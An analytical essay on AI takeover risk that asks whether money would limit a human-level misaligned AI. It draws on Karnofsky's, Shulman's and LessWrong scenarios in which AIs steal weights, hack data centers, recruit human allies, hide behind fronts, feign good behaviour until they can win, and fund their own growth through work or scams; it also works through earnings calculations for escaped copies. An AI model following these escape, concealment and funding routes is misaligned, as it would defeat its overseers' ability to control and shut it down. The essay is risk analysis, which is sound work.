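# Why money could be the main bottleneck for a roughly human-level misaligned AI

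## The argument that money is the bottleneck

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deals largely with misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The classic worry is that such an AI would seek power over people to reach those goals. Many writers have assumed that it would be a superintelligence, far better than people at everything and able to overcome any opposition with its inventions. Others consider a roughly human-level AI, which can do what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer but is not far better than people at everything. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, uses nearly this definition in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where the AIs win because there are so many of them.

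A roughly human-level AI would operate in a world where machines and companies already have owners, and it would usually have to pay for them and for people's work. The argument is that a lack of money would therefore limit such an AI more than a lack of intelligence. Whether this is right depends on whether the AI could earn enough and whether the money would give it power.

A trained AI model consists of a file of learned numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running instance is called a copy. Compute is the hardware and running time needed to train or run AI models. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that runs outside its developer's control. The argument about money fits this case best because the developer no longer supplies the compute.

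### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), which lists a drive to acquire resources among the tendencies that goal-seeking systems will have. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms, and it would play better with money for chess books and tutors. It therefore acquires the subgoals of getting more compute and more money, though nobody programmed either. Omohundro adds that the chess goal does not rule out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

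The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point into what the literature calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Even an AI with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could go on using extra resources to keep checking that it had really made 32. But Bostrom added that agents may use up more than they gain by gathering resources if they lack efficient technology for doing so or compete with others of similar power.

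A roughly human-level AI fits both descriptions. Whether it gains by gathering resources then depends on its earning margin, which is what a copy earns in an hour minus what it costs to run for that hour. If the margin is positive, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep working and saving, but if it is negative, the AI loses money every hour it works.

Philosophers dispute how much this reasoning proves. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a formal decision-theoretic framework and finds some truth in the claim that power serves a wide range of goals. But the claim may predict little, because one cannot always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which does not describe a human-level AI well. The problem is smaller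 for money, since two bank balances rank the same way whatever their owner's goals. Balances alone, however, cannot rank options that also differ in other ways, such as a large account that attracts investigators and a small one that does not.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and he finds that none of the leading defenses establishes one strong enough. He points to a real gap, since it is easy to accept that a chess robot would do better with a bigger budget, but much harder to conclude from this that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

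Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects on the basis of how models behave in practice. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that the theoretical argument rests on hidden assumptions, including that a model pursues one coherent, narrow goal and chooses its means from that goal alone. Actual models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. He still considers misalignment a real risk, because a model could develop a destructive or power-hungry character in some other way. The argument about money assumes an AI that seeks power, so it doesn't depend on how the AI came to seek it.

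### The six premises

1. The AI has some goal that power would serve, and it seeks power for that reason.
2. It lacks decisive technological superiority, meaning technology so far ahead that its owner can overpower everyone else without their cooperation.
3. What it needs belongs to others: compute, human labor, services, and legal cover (the companies, accounts, contracts and representatives that let an actor own and trade without anyone stopping it).
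4. An actor can make what it lacks, take it, receive it as a gift or buy it. At human level, the first three ways are limited.
5. Money buys all four goods, which makes it the general means.
6. The AI starts with little money.

"Seeks" in the first premise implies nothing about inner experience. It means that the AI's behavior steers toward the outcome.

The second premise separates this argument from Bostrom's. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with such powers could do without wealth,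 since superhuman hacking yields hardware and money directly and superhuman research yields weapons. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence could bring any resources on earth under its control, humans included. Ownership hardly matters to an AI like that, but a roughly human-level AI has none of the six powers at that strength, so it has to deal with the owners of the resources it needs.

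Real systems, though, will each have a capability profile, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across skills such as hacking, persuasion, research and business. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but mediocre at business could satisfy premise 2 but not premise 4.

The argument depends most on premise 4, where the word "limited" is vague. Making is the easiest of the three to bound, because an AI can write its own software but needs factories to produce advanced chips. When it tries to take resources, a human-level AI faces defenders of about its own ability, and it can lose stolen compute as soon as the owner notices and switches the machine off. Gifts depend on finding givers, but Karnofsky describes AIs that win human allies through deception, threats or promises and have them rent property and servers. He also describes AIs that stay on a company's machines and only appear to do the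 company's work. Such an AI has compute without any income for as long as nobody looks closely.

An AI could also steal money and use it to rent servers. Money would still be its bottleneck, so this kind of theft is consistent with the argument. The argument is weaker if the AI can steal compute instead, because then it doesn't need money to get servers.

Money is general because its owner can divide it, store it and send it abroad, and because a seller need not share the buyer's aims or even know them. On a gig platform, a website where customers hire people for single tasks, a worker can photograph a building for a fee without learning what the picture is for. Money can even make up for skills the buyer lacks, as when criminals sell their capabilities through crime-as-a-service. But some sellers check who is buying, and people whose loyalty was bought may switch to another bidder. Premise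 5 is therefore doubtful if it means that money buys enough of each good, though it is safe if it means only that money buys some of each.

The premise also covers only an AI's having servers, workers and companies at its disposal. Turning wealth into political or military power, which can be called conversion, needs a separate argument, and none of the six premises supplies it.

Premise 6 describes a rogue AI with no account in its name, not one that already manages a firm's treasury. If the AI starts small, its growth depends on its earning margin and on market depth, which is how much it can sell before the price falls noticeably. A margin that looks large for one copy may disappear when a hundred thousand copies offer the same work.

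### Useful, necessary or binding

Writers who say that an AI "needs money" can mean three different things.

The mildest claim is that money is useful: having more of it raises the AI's chance of success at least slightly. Premises 1 and 3 and the weak reading of premise 5 are enough to support this. Even a superintelligence would have some use for money, which is why economic productivity appears on Bostrom's list.

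Money is necessary if the AI cannot succeed without it. This claim requires premises 1 to 3 and a much stronger version of premise 4, in which making, taking and receiving what the AI needs would fall short even in combination. It must also rule out barter, such as an AI keeping a firm's books in return for time on its servers. A single workable plan that runs on stolen or donated compute would refute the claim. The claim doesn't depend on how much money the AI starts with or on whether money would be enough.

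The bottleneck at a given stage is the input whose increase would most raise the AI's chance of success. The conclusion that money is the bottleneck needs only the mild version of premise 4, but it needs premise 6 and the strong reading of premise 5. It also assumes that more money would help more than additional trusted helpers, time or secrecy, which is not among the six premises.

A resource can be necessary without being the binding constraint. Every AI needs electricity, for example, but electricity is not the binding constraint for an AI that rents servers with power included. The binding constraint can also be something the AI doesn't strictly need. An AI running on donated hardware could in principle do without money, but money could still be its binding constraint if it would gain more from extra cash than from any other resource.

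To see how to find the binding constraint, suppose that every project an AI undertakes requires one trusted human helper and $100,000. An AI with $1 million and no helper can't run any projects, and neither can an AI with ten helpers and no cash.

| Projects possible | $1 million, no helper | Ten helpers, no cash |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After doubling the cash | 0 | 0 (twice nothing) |
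| After doubling the helpers | 0 (twice nothing) | 0 |
| After adding one helper | 1 | 0 |
| After adding $100,000 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling what each AI already has changes nothing, because the rich AI's second million would go unspent and the poor AI's extra helpers would be idle. Doubling an input that starts at zero leaves it at zero, so the last two rows add a first unit instead. The rich AI's bottleneck is trusted people, and the poor AI's is money.

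The example assumes that money can't buy helpers and helpers can't earn money. Suppose instead that $50,000 secures a trustworthy helper. Each project then costs $150,000 in total, so the rich AI can run six projects, and with a second million it can run thirteen. Money is now its binding constraint, although nothing about the AI has changed. Helpers can also supply money. If each of the ten helpers sets aside $1,000 a month from an ordinary job, the poor AI can pay for its first project after ten months. Much of the dispute about money is therefore about whether an AI can pay people to do as it asks and keep quiet about it, and how much that would cost.

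Omohundro's "resource balance principle" helps explain why exchange matters. It concerns the parts of a single system. A system that allocates well moves resources to whichever part would gain most from them, until every part would gain equally from a little more. An AI that could trade freely among cash, helpers and compute would do the same, so no good would stay scarce relative to the rest and only its total budget would limit it. Money is therefore the bottleneck where everything is for sale. Where some needed good is not for sale, that good becomes the bottleneck once the AI has enough cash for the rest, so the bottleneck can change as the AI grows.

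### Getting rich as a partial takeover

Another line of thought treats money as a share of power already, rather than a step toward it. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace (2024) asked what an AI with unusual values would do if it were too weak to take over the world. She thought that hiding their values and waiting for a slim chance at total control was a poor plan for most such systems. They could instead write, make videos or influence the people they talk to, and so shift human values slightly toward their own. She suggested that controlling 1% of the world might be worth roughly 1% of the future in expectation.

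One reader of the essay argued from economics that people gain control of small fractions of the world all the time, by earning income and buying property. More skilled people earn more, and this reader saw no level of skill above which force becomes more profitable than trade, because thieves must coordinate and their victims fight back. Very capable AIs might come to own nearly everything through lawful exchange and never find it worthwhile to take the small remainder by force. This view narrows the gap between wealth and power, because owning property already means controlling part of the world.

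Other readers disagreed, and some argued that permanently eliminating all rivals is worth far more to the AI than the property it would gain, because people who keep even a tiny share might find a way to use it against the AI. A stronger objection at human level is that human institutions retrain or replace AIs whose behavior they dislike, which pushes misaligned AIs toward having either almost no power or a great deal. A misaligned AI that openly grew moderately rich would risk being shut down, whereas a person with odd values could keep the money.

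An AI that holds property through companies and representatives keeps it only while courts, banks and those representatives honor its ownership. Participants in the *Superintelligence* reading group raised the same problem when they discussed a trading program that gathers trillions of dollars. One feared the leverage this would give the people controlling the program. Another expected governments to close the electronic markets before it got that far, and to make share buyers sign on paper in person.

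## Scenarios in which human-level AIs win by numbers and speed

A large enough population of AIs might not need courts and banks to protect its property. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argues that such a population could secure a base that people would struggle to shut down. He sets aside why AIs would want to disempower people and asks whether they could do it if they wanted to and cooperated. By disempowering people, he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

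### From many copies to a protected base

Karnofsky estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI could use its training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. That number is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, programmer or trader.

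The copies can increase their numbers either by earning money to buy or rent more hardware or by finding ways to run on less compute. An AI that halves the compute each copy needs can run twice as many copies for the same rent, as if its budget had doubled. Research can therefore substitute for income, at least for an AI that has enough compute to run experiments.

In an interview about this loop, Karnofsky said that if doubling the number of AIs is enough to double their efficiency again, "there's really no telling where that ends" (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). Speed worries him more than anything else. If AIs spent a decade slightly below human level, a decade at it and a decade slightly above it, he would not be very worried, because people could adapt along the way. He fears that the whole change will take months or a few years.

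People can switch off the servers no matter how many copies are running. If the AIs' hostility became obvious, an attack on the few places that hold most of the machines would greatly reduce the number of copies. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property they control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

He suggests several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. They could reward human allies with valuable inventions and advice on getting rich. Since the allies would own the headquarters on paper, the authorities would find it hard to spot. The AIs might also use threats to win over a political leader or the head of an AI company. AIs that already operate drones and other weapons could defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government that has some.

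The headquarters then grows as its AIs earn money and buy more property, compute and factories. It could become dangerous enough that other countries hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today. The AIs could also spread over several sites, some of them on other people's hardware. In the final stage, Karnofsky imagines AIs elsewhere joining in. People could shut those AIs down, but they would then get little use from their own servers and robots, and the headquarters would pull further ahead.

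Money matters most in the middle of this scenario, when the AIs have a foothold and use it to buy land and machines. They gain much of that foothold through persuasion, threats or deception, and they win through weapons or control of other people's computers. Karnofsky says little about how a headquarters would turn wealth into military superiority, beyond pointing to the size of its workforce.

### Wide and restricted deployment

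The essay's appendix describes two different worlds, and the importance of money differs sharply between them.

In the first scenario, wide deployment, people create a huge population of AIs because it is profitable. The AIs take part in high-level company decisions and may operate cars, robots and military aircraft. Some get caught misbehaving, but most behave well and wait, much as people on the brink of revolt avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail.

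These AIs need no income to multiply, because their owners pay for the servers and order more copies as long as the work looks worthwhile. An extra million dollars would barely help hundreds of millions of copies already running, but one site safe from shutdown would help them a great deal. The AIs could rent such a site if they had money, but they would have difficulty finding people who will hold it for them and keep quiet. The main bottleneck is therefore secrecy, coordination or trusted helpers rather than money.

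In Karnofsky's other world, people deliberately restrict deployment, confining human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. Borrowing a description from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, he calls this world "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who can rent a lot of compute can create a lot of AIs, and their earnings and research can produce still more. In this scenario, one AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts earning money. It rents more servers with the proceeds, until its human allies are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting machines to run trading strategies.

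Here the AI has to pay for its own growth, except for what it can steal or save by becoming more efficient. Money is its bottleneck from soon after it escapes until it can afford a protected base. Karnofsky still considers this world more dangerous in many ways, because a lone AI would face little competition for server space. Few other AIs would be selling the same work, which should also help its earnings.

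The scenario still begins with hacking, which a human-level AI might fail at. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said that hacking was not really central. An AI could make money from ordinary email scams or legitimate work on a gig platform, rent a server, and install a copy of itself there, which could also earn money. The AI could then rent servers instead of hacking into them, provided it can already run somewhere long enough to earn the first rent.

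The world of 2026 looks much more like Karnofsky's wide-deployment scenario than his restricted one. Companies and households use AI models every day, and developers and their customers pay for the data centers. But the wide-deployment scenario also assumes that the deployed AIs would act together, and they might not, however many copies are in use. An AI that escaped in 2026 without allies among the others would gain nothing from their servers. It would have to pay for its own, bidding against AI companies for hardware and competing with lawful copies for work. Money would probably constrain it even more than it would constrain the lone AI in Karnofsky's restricted scenario.

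### What AIs pay for in other stories

*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* is a story from the online forum LessWrong about a large language model (LLM), an AI trained mainly on text. A fictional American company trains the model to maximize the profit of a small firm that the company set up for the purpose. The model discovers that robbing banks by computer pays better than any business that depends on people, who work slowly and sometimes want to meet in person. It needs more copies of itself to rob more banks, so it breaks into a data center in Montana and then one in China.

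The developers investigate about 20 hours after the first large attack begins. They need a couple of hours to get the original model switched off, and eight more to persuade officials to shut down the data center in Montana. By then other copies are running in China, Iran and Europe. The copies in China and Iran offer to help destabilize the United States, and in exchange the two governments let them use a substantial part of the available compute.

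The model has plenty of money throughout, from theft, trading and a fast-growing internet business, but it gets its compute by stealing and bartering. Its legal cover is free because the developer registered the firm. It first hires people two weeks after the start, to help build robots. By then it can design machines that replace people at most tasks, so in this story the AI pays wages only after surpassing human level.

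The writer describes the scenario as one about human-level AI, but the model in it is superhuman at hacking. The premise that a human-level AI can take only a limited amount from others therefore doesn't hold from the start, and the story is more informative about an AI with one exceptional skill than about one that matches people across the board. The writer concludes that almost any takeover at human level depends on the model copying its weights to a separate data center, so protecting the weights from the model itself could be a very promising defense.

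A commenter found the opening implausible. They argued that a simulated business realistic enough to train on would amount to a simulation of the whole world, and that a developer would watch closely when it first let such a model operate in real markets. The writer replied that engineers sometimes leave a training run unwatched for a day. That makes the slow response more believable, but it doesn't address the objection about simulation.

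Shulman described more routes to takeover in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. AIs could threaten mutual destruction with biological weapons, seize physical infrastructure through cyberattacks, build robot armies, or scatter small "seed" AIs that nobody could fully eliminate. They could also offer technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. None of these is a purchase, though the offer to countries is barter and works only if the AI has inventions that a government wants and can't get elsewhere. A robot army needs factories and materials, but a collaborating country could supply both.

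Shulman also expects AI to be improving very rapidly by the time it reaches human level, so it would soon surpass it. This may be why money matters so little in his account, because an AI that will soon have far better technology has less need to save money.

Other writers imagine people handing more and more of the economy, and eventually the military, to millions of roughly human-level AIs over a few years, without any AI escaping. Each country keeps going because it fears falling behind, although everyone can see where this leads. People give the AIs compute and weapons to do their jobs. In a milder version, the AIs earn money legally and become richer than people, but keep the existing system of property because AIs with different values need it to deal with one another. Money then serves mainly to divide up power that people have already given away.

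A company or government could also pay misaligned AIs to turn themselves in, for example by promising each one its own data center with free electricity. An AI that doubts it could win a fight might find this the better deal. But it would have to trust people to keep the promise, and no court would currently enforce it on the AI's behalf.

### Putting hundreds of millions of copies to work

Karnofsky's numbers matter only if the copies can do something useful. One reader who went through his essay claim by claim doubted that anyone could manage so many. A manager at a commodity trading firm who received a thousand new employees, let alone a million, would have to write job descriptions and decide who reports to whom. A thousand office workers need much more of this than a million drones watching a city, because the drones all do much the same thing, while office workers without it will get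 in each other's way and tell customers different things.

The same reader saw ways around the problem. Scientific research may divide into parts that copies can work on separately, companies will have had years of practice with weaker AIs, and more capable AIs could supervise the rest. AIs working for themselves would not need human managers, though they would still have to divide up the work.

Research seems less likely to produce income quickly. A new drug or machine has to go through repeated redesign, testing, regulatory approval and marketing, which can take many years, while the first developer of human-level AI might be only six months to two years ahead of its rivals. An established company could borrow against its inventions in the meantime. An AI hiding behind a human ally could try the same, but lenders would want to know where the inventions came from. Software and trading pay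 sooner, and Karnofsky mentions trading repeatedly. But market depth limits how much trading can earn, so hundreds of millions of copies can't all support themselves that way.

This objection is weaker in the wide-deployment scenario. There, people look for work that the copies can do and run fewer copies if they can't find enough. That leaves fewer AIs, but they still need no income of their own. Under restricted deployment, the escaped AI has only a few copies at first, so they are easy to manage, but slow income delays every later step.

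The critic also thought that Karnofsky had left out governments. A country that feared a rival's lead in AI would probably pay for its own program and move it to hardened sites with their own power supply and an isolated staff. The government would then have paid for much of what an AI headquarters needs. For this reason, the critic found a takeover plausible even without hundreds of millions of copies.

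### Bodies, rival AIs and warning signs

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could still be a threat because they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He asks readers to picture an enormous, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. The comparison also supports the argument about money, because people on another planet would own nothing here and would have to persuade, deceive, threaten or pay someone on Earth for every physical task they couldn't do through a machine.

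Karnofsky also argues that AIs spread across many companies and governments won't keep each other in check if they collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against humans. The relevant comparison is then between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

A year later he put more weight on the possibility that the AIs would not cooperate. He told Wiblin and Harris that roughly human-level systems might be unable to coordinate well or to overcome humans reliably, and might therefore keep helping them. In one good outcome he described, safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and help stop them, much as law-abiding people keep criminals in check today.

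The two positions are compatible, because they differ only in how many AIs are on the same side. Copies of one model probably have similar goals, but models from competing companies may not. If only a minority is misaligned, the other AIs compete with it for paid work and help guard the servers it might steal. Such a minority needs money much more than the united population in Karnofsky's essay.

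Karnofsky is pessimistic about warning signs in the essay. He expects some, but he notes that in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. He was more hopeful in the interview about tests of what AIs can do, because he guessed that AIs would become able to do something alarming, such as copying themselves without help, before they could reliably hide their abilities from testers.

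It is hard to test what an AI would do with power. Karnofsky compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which the king hands his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns what they are like only after he has given up power. An AI might behave well in every test because it has no chance of winning there, then behave differently once it does.

The way an AI grows also affects how easily people could notice it. An AI that rents servers leaves a record of payments and contracts, but when an AI multiplies because its owner orders more copies, it leaves no such record and its growth looks like commercial success.

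### What a coherent story can establish

Karnofsky doesn't expect his stories to come true. He told Wiblin and Harris that he thinks better with specifics, so he invents a detailed future and then checks which general conclusions still hold without the details. He came to stress the security of model weights because he found it hard to write a story that ended well after a malicious person had stolen them.

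A scenario can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each step could follow from the one before and none needs an ability the AI is supposed to lack. The LessWrong story partly fails this test for human-level AI because of the hacking. Karnofsky's two cases do better, though both rely on people failing to notice a great deal.

A coherent story may still be very unlikely. If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about a 26% chance of happening. Extra detail makes a story easier to picture but adds steps that could fail. But the total risk could be higher than the chance of any single story, because other stories might lead to the same result.

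Agreement among the stories is also weaker evidence than it looks. Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussing the essay with him, takes the "dry tinder" image from him, and told Wiblin that he gets much of the substance of his views from Shulman and other researchers. Their accounts of AIs that recruit allies or bargain with countries are therefore not independent.

Estimates of how likely a takeover is have to come from outside these scenarios, and they are unstable. In *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman says his estimate of the chance of a forcible takeover varies from day to day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he expected people to have far more time to prepare. That figure depended on a guess about how fast AI would advance, which details about headquarters or human allies could not have supplied.

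Wide deployment gives misaligned AIs their most plausible way to succeed without money, because people supply the compute and the AIs might get a safe site through threats or promises. Whether this would work depends on how many AIs would join and how long they could keep the plan secret.

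## Calculations of what many AI copies could earn

The several hundred million copies that Karnofsky describes run on the developer's hardware, but an escaped AI that has to pay for its own hardware can run only as many copies as it can fund from their earnings.

### Where 300 million copies come from

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* derives the number from two estimates. Training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip), and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the training total by the running rate gives the time for which the same compute could run a single copy:

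10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for a year. If training took a year, the training hardware could run 300 million copies at once. If training took only four months, the hardware must be three times as powerful, so it could run 900 million copies at once.

Both inputs are rough. Karnofsky adapted them from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much compute a human-level AI would need. His figure for the compute needed to run one copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, the number of copies falls to about 30 million.

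A thief who copies the weights doesn't get this compute, because the machines that performed the 10^30 training operations stay with the developer. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to obtain 10^14 operations a second of compute for each copy.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that these performed about 10^25 operations a day. Each chip therefore performed about 2.4 × 10^14 operations a second, enough to run two or three of Karnofsky's copies. Running 300 million copies would take about 125 million such chips. The world had about 20 million in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a chip costs $30,000, an AI with $1 million can buy 33 of them and run about 80 copies.

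### How many copies companies can run today

Epoch AI measured work by counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. This is better than counting operations, because nobody knows how many the brain performs. OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens. OpenAI's daily output would therefore match that of 80 million people if a model's token were worth as much as a person's.

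On many tasks it is worth less. When GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do.

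Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, used a simpler conversion in which an H100 does about one hour of expert work in half an hour, again on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips would equal about a million people working around the clock.

Forecasts for 2027 give larger numbers because they assume faster copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Both forecasts concern AIs well above human level. A copy at 50 times human speed can sell as much work as 50 copies at human speed, but it needs 50 times as many orders as one of them to stay busy.

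Companies use far fewer agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps) for their own research. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that about 30,000 were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. This figure shows roughly how many agents one leading developer finds worth running for itself, but it doesn't measure the company's capacity because it leaves out everything that customers run.

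### What an hour of work costs

Published figures for the cost of running an AI to do an hour of human work differ by a factor of more than thirty. Epoch AI put the cost of GPT-5 at $1 to $10 for a task that takes a software engineer an hour. *On economics of ASI agents* prices a model call at roughly $0.02 to $0.55 and assumes 50 to 120 calls for each hour of human work, or $1 to $66 an hour.

Agents doing research cost more than the lowest of these figures. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 spent a total of 800 hours on an AI safety problem. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training the smaller models used in their experiments.

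OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. These figures imply an average of at least $940. The research organization ran about 25 hours of agent work for every eight-hour human workday, so an agent-hour cost at least about $38.

A rogue AI might pay less than this. Customer prices include the seller's profit, while an AI that holds its own weights pays only for hardware and power. Much paid work also takes less compute than research. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would need. But an AI that reasons at length to reach human level will use more compute for each hour of work, so the first such copies could be few and expensive.

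### The earnings formula

A population of N copies earns a yearly profit of

N × 8,760 × (u·w − c)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the share of hours that the copies manage to sell, w is the price of an hour and c is the cost of running a copy for an hour. The AI pays c for every hour but receives w only for the hours it sells. The part in brackets is the earning margin.

As an illustration, if 10,000 AI copies ran around the clock at a cost of $2 an hour each and sold 30% of their hours at $30 an hour, each would earn an average of $9 an hour. That is $7 more than it costs to run, so together they would make a profit of about $613 million a year. If they sold only 5% of their hours, each would earn an average of $1.50 an hour, and together they would lose about $44 million a year. They would break even when the share of hours sold equals the hourly running cost divided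 by the hourly price, which is about 6.7% here.

The table replaces the invented price and cost with sourced ones. The $50 to $100 is Epoch AI's figure for an hour of a software engineer's time, and the $22 is the running cost from Anthropic's experiment.

| Price per hour (w) | Running cost (c) | Hours sold (u) | Margin | Yearly result, 10,000 copies | Break-even u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $2 | 30% | $7.00 | +$613 million | 6.7% |
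| $30 | $2 | 5% | −$0.50 | −$44 million | 6.7% |
| $30 | $22 | 30% | −$13.00 | −$1.14 billion | 73% |
| $50 | $22 | 30% | −$7.00 | −$613 million | 44% |
| $100 | $22 | 30% | $8.00 | +$701 million | 22% |
| $50 | $10 | 30% | $5.00 | +$438 million | 20% |

At a running cost of $22, a copy has to charge close to a senior engineer's rate to make money. An anonymous seller is unlikely to get that rate, especially when clients can buy the same work from lawful AIs. The share of hours sold, u, depends on both finding clients and doing work they accept, so a copy that often fails has a low u even if it is always busy.

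The formula underestimates the profit of an AI that can switch off idle copies. If the AI rents hardware by the hour and runs a copy only when there is work, it avoids most of the cost of unsold time. It still pays for the hours spent looking for clients and doing jobs that clients reject, and it loses the discount for long rentals.

Research into efficiency can also raise the margin, but copies earn nothing while they do it. Halving a running cost of $2 adds only $1 to the margin, while halving $22 adds $11, which turns the $50 engineer's row in the table from a large loss into a profit. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current AI progress, so 80 copies would be a small research group by comparison.

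### How fast reinvested profit grows

Suppose the AI keeps the $7 margin and each new copy needs $30,000 of hardware. A copy earns $168 a day and pays for another in 179 days. The new copies also earn, so if the AI spends its profit as it comes in, the population grows by 0.56% a day. It doubles in

(0.693 × $30,000) ÷ ($7 × 24) ≈ 124 days

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts a steady growth rate into a doubling time.

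An AI that started with ten copies would have 10,000 after ten doublings of about four months each, or about three years and five months in total. This is fast by industry standards. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, so it took about eleven months to double, even with investors' money. An AI with ten copies has the advantage of being small enough that neither chip makers nor clients would notice its growth.

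If the AI rents and only has to pay a month in advance, a new copy at $2 an hour needs $1,460 instead of $30,000. With the same margin and clients who pay immediately, the population doubles every six days and goes from ten copies to 10,000 in two months. A shortage of starting money would then limit the AI's growth only briefly. After that, growth would depend on finding enough clients, and extra cash would do little to help with that.

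### Where a falling price stops growth

Both doubling times assume that each copy can charge as much when there are 10,000 copies as when there are ten. In practice, the AI has to lower its price to win more work. How soon it has to do this depends partly on the size of the market. Upwork, one of the largest gig platforms for office work, reported that clients spent about $4 billion through it in 2024.

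A simple price rule fits a market of this size:

w = $30 ÷ (1 + N/50,000)

The first copies charge almost $30, and the price has halved by the time there are 50,000 of them. If the copies still sell 30% of their hours, their total sales approach but never exceed $3.9 billion a year as more copies join. This rule is an assumption, since nobody has measured how prices on these platforms would respond to such a seller. The table again uses a running cost of $2, and its last column shows how long the population would take to double if the margin stayed at that level.

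| Copies | Price per hour | Margin | Yearly profit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $25.00 | $5.50 | $482 million | 158 days |
| 50,000 | $15.00 | $2.50 | $1.10 billion | 347 days |
| 100,000 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $876 million | 866 days |
| 175,000 | $6.67 | $0.00 | $0 | No growth |

Total profit peaks at about 56,000 copies and $1.1 billion a year. Beyond that, each extra copy still covers its own cost, but it lowers prices, which reduces the other copies' combined income by more than its own profit. Copies that cooperate would stop multiplying at that point, while copies that each kept their own profit would continue until there were 175,000 and none made a profit. Having to pay for replacing worn-out chips out of the same margin would stop growth sooner.

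At the peak, with 56,000 copies, the AI would sell about $2.1 billion of work a year, more than half of what clients spent on Upwork. If it could take a tenth of clients' total spending without attracting attention, it would have sales of $400 million and a smaller profit.

The AI could sell its work on many platforms at once or work directly for companies. It could also take contracts that now go to consultancies and outsourcing firms, a far larger market than gig work. Those clients usually want to know whom they are hiring, so the AI would first need legal cover.

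### Trading instead of selling work

Quantitative trading, buying and selling based on statistical patterns that computers find in market data, needs no clients. Its profits depend on the trader's capital and on how many mispriced assets the trader can find, so the formula for sold hours doesn't apply.

The best-known trading record belongs to Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, put its average return at 66% a year before fees over three decades. An AI that started with $100,000 and earned this return every year would need about 18 years to reach $1 billion. It might do better at first, because small trades barely affect prices. But there is no obvious reason to expect an AI that is only as capable as skilled people to beat the best of them, who already trade with computers.

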